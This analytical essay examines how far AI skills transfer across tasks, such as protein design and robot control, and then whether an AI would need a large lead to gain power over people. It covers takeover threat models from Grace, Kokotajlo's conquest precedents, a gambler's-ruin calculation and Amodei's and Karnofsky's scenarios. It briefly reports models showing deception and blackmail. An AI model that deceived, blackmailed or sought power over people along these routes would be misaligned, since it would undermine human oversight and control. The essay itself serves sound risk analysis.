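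A second protein project by some of the same researchers had a worse side effect. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to output protein structures. Its accuracy on 350 general academic questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. This is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. Training on the same subject can therefore help or harm other skills, depending on how developers do it.

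### General models that design proteins

General-purpose models are also entering fields that used to need specialised systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets, as many drugs do. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their target.

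That is 10.9%, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design system. Newer specialised systems do better still. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports success rates of 36% to 88% for small binding proteins. These comparisons are rough because the targets and laboratory methods differed, and the choice of target matters a great deal. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on a Japanese news site, reports that 18 of OpenAI's 35 successes bound to a single target and only one to the hardest.

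OpenAI's models look stronger on tests that a computer marks.

| Computer-marked task | OpenAI's model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% came from an unreleased internal model, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. oaoage adds that the models may have memorised parts of some tests and were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

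A general model that can design proteins is good evidence that one system can have very different skills. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because its results don't show whether its skill at protein design came from training on mathematics and programming or from reading many thousands of papers about proteins.

### Sixty-one successes out of 100

Controlling a robot is a harder test for language models because learning from text gives them little practice at moving a hand. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 43.

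Astra never failed at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them put a piece of laundry in the washing machine and left it there.

RoboColiseum, another simulated contest, compared general models with specialised robot programs. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the general models were far better at following instructions and understanding space. But all four general models lost to Paimon, a specialised program, on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it easily once the instructions mentioned the handles.

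How much a language model can do also depends on what it controls. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with a real humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before. GPT Astra, a general model, tidied up by choosing among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, while specialised software moved the limbs.

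### Time horizons in different fields

METR compares very different abilities using a model's time horizon. This is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across several fields, using rougher data than in its main work on software. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for programming, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon for programming would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes for screen tasks.

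However, the horizons were growing at similar rates. With a doubling every four months, a field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter is only about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These figures are more than a year old and don't describe what the best models can do now, but they are still good evidence that abilities can be very uneven at any given time while most of them improve.

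A person can put a shirt into a washing machine in a few seconds, so the time horizon for that task looks even shorter than the one for using a screen. The time a person takes is a poor measure of a task's difficulty when evolution has made the task easy for people.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the laundry

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that people do not have general intelligence and that AI developers should stop aiming for it. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis thinks brains are general in a weaker sense, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

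Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made people very good at the skills they needed to survive, and people then defined generality by those skills. Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

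They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. A calculation supports them. Most rules that turn 60 yes-or-no facts into a single yes-or-no answer have no pattern, and writing one down takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁸. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses could not store it even at 100 bits per synapse. But nobody needs to learn a rule with no pattern, so this limit is weak evidence about how many useful things a person or a machine can learn.

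Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, because resources are limited, a system that concentrates all its effort on one task should do better at it than a system that spreads the same effort over many. They add that different tasks can interfere with one another during training, and conclude that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. They would rather judge an AI by how quickly it learns new skills, and their goal is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything they do, and to do useful tasks they can't.

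Some of the experiments support them. Specialised systems still produce more proteins that bind and handle objects better than general ones, and the academic scores in *Calpha* fell after protein training. Other experiments count against them. Practising on proteins improved scores on all ten unrelated tests in the earlier study, and training on six fields together did not generally make a model worse at any one of them. GPT-6.2 can also design working proteins while controlling a robot well enough to play the piano, although it has not yet managed to do laundry.

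The argument from limited resources depends on the general system and the specialised one having similar budgets, which they rarely do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took several thousand times as much computation to train as AlphaFold 2, so a general model could in principle devote less than a thousandth of its training computation to proteins and still match the specialist's total. Budgets also grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more hardware with more efficient methods, increases about tenfold a year. A developer who split a budget evenly between 1,000 tasks could then give each one as much as a specialist could have used on a single task three years earlier. The specialist could keep its lead if its budget grew too, but the general system could still be far better than people.

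Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system might match a specialist if it develops specialised parts, for example by sending protein questions to one part of the network and chess questions to another. Such a design is reasonable engineering, but allowing for it makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could explain any success of a general model this way. Whether the AI's skills come from one part or many also matters little to someone competing with it.

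Hassabis's claim is even harder to test, because training a small model for 200 steps shows little about what it could learn with unlimited time, memory and data. The results count against a stronger view, which he did not defend in his reply, that a system good at one difficult task will automatically be good at the rest. Training on mathematics did not improve logic much in most of these experiments, and the most capable language models cannot yet load a dishwasher.

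### Buying skills one at a time

Even if transfer between tasks were weak, AI could become broadly capable if developers could train it directly on nearly every valuable task. An AI with 10,000 separately trained skills could replace as many workers as one whose skills all came from a single underlying ability. Transfer would then mainly affect the cost of training. If training on one task also taught a model nine similar ones, its developer would have to pay for training on only a tenth as many tasks.

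The American government's O*NET database lists about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. If preparing practice material and a way to mark the results cost $1 million per task, the total would be $19 billion, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies together spend on data centres in a year. The $1 million is an assumption, and many of the tasks are broad enough to need several kinds of training.

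The real cost would vary enormously between tasks. It is low where a program can write the problems and check the answers. Liu and colleagues generated 12,000 training questions from 1,000 known protein structures without paying anybody to label them. Physical tasks need more human work. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times before a model learns to do it alone. At 500 five-minute demonstrations per task and $50 an hour for the operator, wages would be about $2,100 per task, or $21 million for 10,000 tasks. That excludes the robots and any extra demonstrations for different rooms and objects.

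Computing costs are also falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a workload that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 within five years. Human labour does not get cheaper at that rate, so the most expensive skills to train may be those that only an expert can judge, or whose results take years to appear. A developer could pay experienced diplomats to mark practice negotiations, but could not wait a decade after each one to see whether the peace lasted.

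Nobody can prepare practice problems for an unforeseen situation, such as an outbreak of an unknown disease. A model facing one would have to rely on transfer or learn quickly from a few attempts, as the models in the robot test tried to do with their five practice runs.

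## Would an AI need a large lead on every task to gain power over people?

An AI that can't do some ordinary tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, could still be dangerous if its best skills were the ones that bring power. Grace doubts that intelligence brings as much power as people suppose. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also bring power, and she knows of no reason to think that a large enough lead in intelligence must outweigh a lack of everything else.

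### Alice and Bob

Grace argues that human-level intelligence alone gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes," comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power came from intelligence, but almost all of it was that of the people who lived between Alice and him, who shared their discoveries and built on them. Bob also benefits from better cooperation, through banks and instant messaging, while Alice had at most an occasional meeting of several tribes.

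The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected evidence for this view in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people found plenty to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it safely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that takes the danger seriously, accepts that one uneducated person without help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

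This is strong evidence that a lone genius could not think their way to power from nothing, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has read most of what people have written, because that AI starts with the knowledge Bob inherited. A fairer comparison is between a genius and an average person who are both alive now. Grace says they live similarly, but a person's standard of living is a poor measure of what their thinking achieved. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations.

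Grace points out that even von Neumann did not make the Manhattan Project quick. This applies better to a modern AI, at least to a single system, but has little bearing on an AI that runs as a hundred thousand copies. The example also reflects a physical bottleneck, since most of the project's workers were building and running plants to make uranium and plutonium.

### Elephants, gnats and Mensa

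Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Chimpanzees are likewise more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. These examples refute the rule that the more intelligent species ends up in charge. But elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, and neither builds much on the discoveries of earlier generations. Humans do build on earlier discoveries, and they now largely decide whether elephants survive. Even human control has limits, since mosquitoes still kill about 600,000 people a year by spreading malaria. Humans are the only example of a species that became dominant through intelligence, so nobody can tell how large a lead an AI would need.

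Grace also observes that clever people do not run the world. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average, a high IQ raises income only modestly, and Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, has little influence in the world. Mensa is a weak example, because it is mainly a social club and only around one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million people who would qualify has joined. The general observation is better evidence, since many clever people do want power and lose to rivals with more money or charm. But it covers only differences within the human range, and IQ tests do not measure everything an AI might be good at.

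### Money, allies and permission

A person's power in a modern society depends on whether other people employ, pay and listen to them. Grace expects AI systems to be at a disadvantage here. They may have no right to own property or vote, their earnings may go to their owners, and people have good reason to distrust a system whose values they can't check. An AI somewhat more capable than people might therefore make its owner rich without gaining power itself.

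Distrust may not be much of a barrier if the AI is useful enough. Amodei reports that AI models have shown deception and blackmail, but also that AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic. Without legal rights, an AI couldn't hold wealth in its own name, but it might still gain power by influencing people who have those rights.

Grace thinks the standard argument about AI proves too much because it would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, yet people generally keep them under control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains a good reply, which is that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, but neither has to be true of an organisation made up only of AI systems. Even human corporations have sometimes escaped control. By 1803 the East India Company, a British trading firm, had a private army of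 about 260,000 and ruled much of India.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that many of Grace's objections do not apply to a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems until one could overpower humanity, and do not claim that an AI slightly smarter than a person could do so. Developers would keep going partly because competition makes tasks harder. For example, winning an election is harder if the other party also has an AI to place its advertisements.

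But people's defences may improve too. A soldier with a machine gun could have defeated a small medieval army, but couldn't take over a city alone today, because others have modern weapons too. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether AI improves faster than people can adapt.

### An AI engineer or an AI chief executive?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people in many fields, and may even learn to carry out plans over several years. They imagine two competing companies, one consisting entirely of AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI company to have little or no advantage.

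Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help engineers much more than leaders, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. People can test a program or a bridge design soon after an engineer finishes it. A strategy for a company or country takes years, involves many people who react to it, and is hard to judge until someone has tried it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that better reasoning has diminishing returns wherever reliable information runs out. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where crime is likely, but no system could work out exactly who will commit a crime and when.

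It is also hard to train an AI in long-range strategy. Suppose an AI gets a reward only when it completes a plan, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a five-step plan 59% of the time but a 50-step plan only 0.5% of the time, so it will rarely find out what works. A chess program can also go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which is impossible in a real war.

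A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that language models trained only to predict the next word had still learned a reasonable amount about how events unfold over long periods. Skill at long-range planning might therefore transfer from other training, though understanding how wars usually go doesn't guarantee the ability to win one.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 1.2 above average but earned a third as much. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

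The critic considered this the weakest part of the essay, because experience and other abilities also matter and companies do not always choose the best leaders. A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose companies choose the 0.1% of people who would perform best as leaders, and test scores correlate with that performance at 0.25. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chosen leaders will score on average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the Swedish figure. So the data are consistent with intelligence helping leaders about as much as it helps people in other jobs.

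Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on people having AI tools of their own. A reader of Grace's essay objected that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person working with one. That eventually happened in chess, but it will happen in strategy only if the person stops adding anything useful. Even before then, a human leader will find it hard to tell good AI advice from bad if nobody can judge a strategy until it has been tried. The same critic also warned that people might come to rely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems, which would protect them only if the defending systems were trustworthy.

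### A few decisive tasks

An AI could gain power over people without being better than them at everything. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The paper deliberately sets this bar low and acknowledges that some systems above it might not be very threatening. The tasks that bring power also change with technology and society.

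*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers historical examples of a modest lead bringing great power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers, although his enemies sometimes had more cannons.

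Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with skilful strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. Disease is the main competing explanation. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but dropped this caveat after reading three long histories. Albuquerque succeeded without the help of plague, but he captured ports rather than empires.

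These cases are good evidence that a small force can win without a large lead in everything. There is no reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the cases are not evidence that higher intelligence wins. They partly support Grace's argument, since Cortés could not have won without allies. But he had almost none when he landed, so starting without allies is not necessarily a lasting weakness for someone who is good at winning them.

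Another critic of Grace compared her argument about headroom to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of thinking there is a fixed amount of work to do. By 1900 there was little left to improve in horseshoes, but there was much to gain from inventing better cars. Similarly, an AI might gain power through a new technology even if people were already close to the limit at every existing task. This is a good reply when the limit applies to a particular product or method. It is less convincing when the task is predicting chaotic events, because inventing new tasks does not make those events more predictable.

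### When small edges add up

Grace asks why someone with more intelligence but fewer resources should gradually take control from someone with more resources. A simple betting game, known as the gambler's ruin problem, shows when this would happen. Two players stake one coin per round until one of them has all the coins. If a player starts with a of the n coins and wins each round with probability p, the chance of ending up with everything is

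(1 − r^a) / (1 − r^n), where r = (1 − p)/p.

If p is exactly 50%, the chance is simply a/n. Suppose the weaker player starts with 10 coins and the stronger one with 630.

| Weaker player's chance of winning each round | Chance of ending up with all 640 coins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 51% | 33% |
| 55% | 87% |

A small edge can therefore overcome a very large difference in resources, but only over many rounds. With a 55% chance of winning each round, the game lasts more than 5,000 rounds on average. If the player with fewer coins had to stake everything each time, they would need six wins in a row, which would happen only 2.8% of the time. A business that makes thousands of small deals is closer to the first game, while a coup is closer to staking everything at once. Unlike in the game, the side with more resources can also stop playing, change the rules or learn from its opponent, and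 an AI whose winnings all go to its owner accumulates no resources of its own.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a country with a small lead in AI could use it to develop better AI and gain a much larger lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that an AI able to defeat rivals equipped with today's AI might not defeat rivals whose AI is only slightly less advanced than it is. A lead of a few months is much less useful if competitors can copy the latest advances within weeks.

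### Fifty million geniuses

An AI could also gain an advantage from numbers and speed without having better ideas than the best people. Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, who think ten times as fast as other people. If speed and numbers were interchangeable, they would do as much thinking as 500 million such people. Amodei thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

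Karnofsky's version of the argument depends only on the number of AIs. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he warns of an AI "population explosion". *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* quotes his analogy of a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming without first asking how intelligent those humans were.

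Large numbers of AI copies would not automatically do useful work, though. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* expresses doubt that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that the workers would be useful in most industries. Copies may also share the same blind spots, and they would not necessarily be on the same side. If five rival governments each controlled 10 million of Amodei's geniuses, none would have an advantage in numbers.

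Grace argues that people became powerful by sharing knowledge and working together, which implies that AI systems that did both better could become more powerful still. She accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems could eventually develop their own culture much faster than people do, because they can share experience directly.

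They could learn only so much this way. Grace notes that people also pick up knowledge from customs, from one another and from objects such as factories, and some of it may never appear on the internet. Heylighen argues that language models advanced quickly by absorbing knowledge people had already collected, and that learning more about the world requires physical work that no AI could do alone. For now, AI therefore depends on people's cooperation. It would depend on them less if robots could run laboratories and factories, as Amodei expects they eventually will.

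### Headroom and transfer in strategy

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes solving technical problems from strategic competence, which includes anticipating how others will respond and changing plans when something fails. How much an AI could gain from strategic competence depends on how much room there is above human ability in strategy, and on how well an advantage in subjects such as mathematics and programming carries over to it.

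| Headroom in strategy | Transfer into strategy | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A very capable AI will probably be a superhuman strategist, even if nobody meant to build one |
| High | Low | AI will far surpass people at strategy only if someone trains it to |
| Low | High | AI will roughly match the best human strategists, so numbers, speed and resources matter most |
| Low | Low | People with AI tools will keep up in strategy, and AI could gain power mainly through other decisive tasks |

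The standard argument for AI risk is strongest if there is a lot of room above human intelligence and a cognitive advantage carries across tasks. An AI would still start without money, allies or legal rights, but getting them is partly a matter of strategy, so a large enough lead could make up for not having them. Human leaders with ordinary AI tools would be at a serious disadvantage whenever they made the final decision themselves.

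If there is a lot of room above human intelligence but skill at one task carries over poorly to others, an AI could be a brilliant engineer and a poor strategist. Anyone who thinks it would outmanoeuvre people has to explain where it learned to do so. Developers could choose not to train it in strategy, but governments and companies would have a strong incentive to train it, perhaps using war games or business simulations for faster feedback. The first to succeed might gain great power over other people even if the AI always obeyed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive lead could turn the present system of independent states into a hierarchy.

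If there is little room above human intelligence but a cognitive advantage carries across tasks, each AI might be as good a strategist as the best human general or politician, but not much better. Karnofsky's argument would then matter most, because there could be millions of these AIs. People could have equally good advisers, so the balance of power would depend on how many AI systems worked for each side and what else each side controlled.

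Barak and Edelman's view is most likely to hold if there is little room above human intelligence and an advantage on one task carries over little to others. Their argument depends mainly on the first condition, because they accept that someone might build an AI with long-term goals even if ordinary training does not produce one. It also depends on people's AI tools being reliable. Even if all these conditions hold, an AI far better than people at hacking or designing weapons could give great power to whoever controlled it, or gain that power itself if nobody did.
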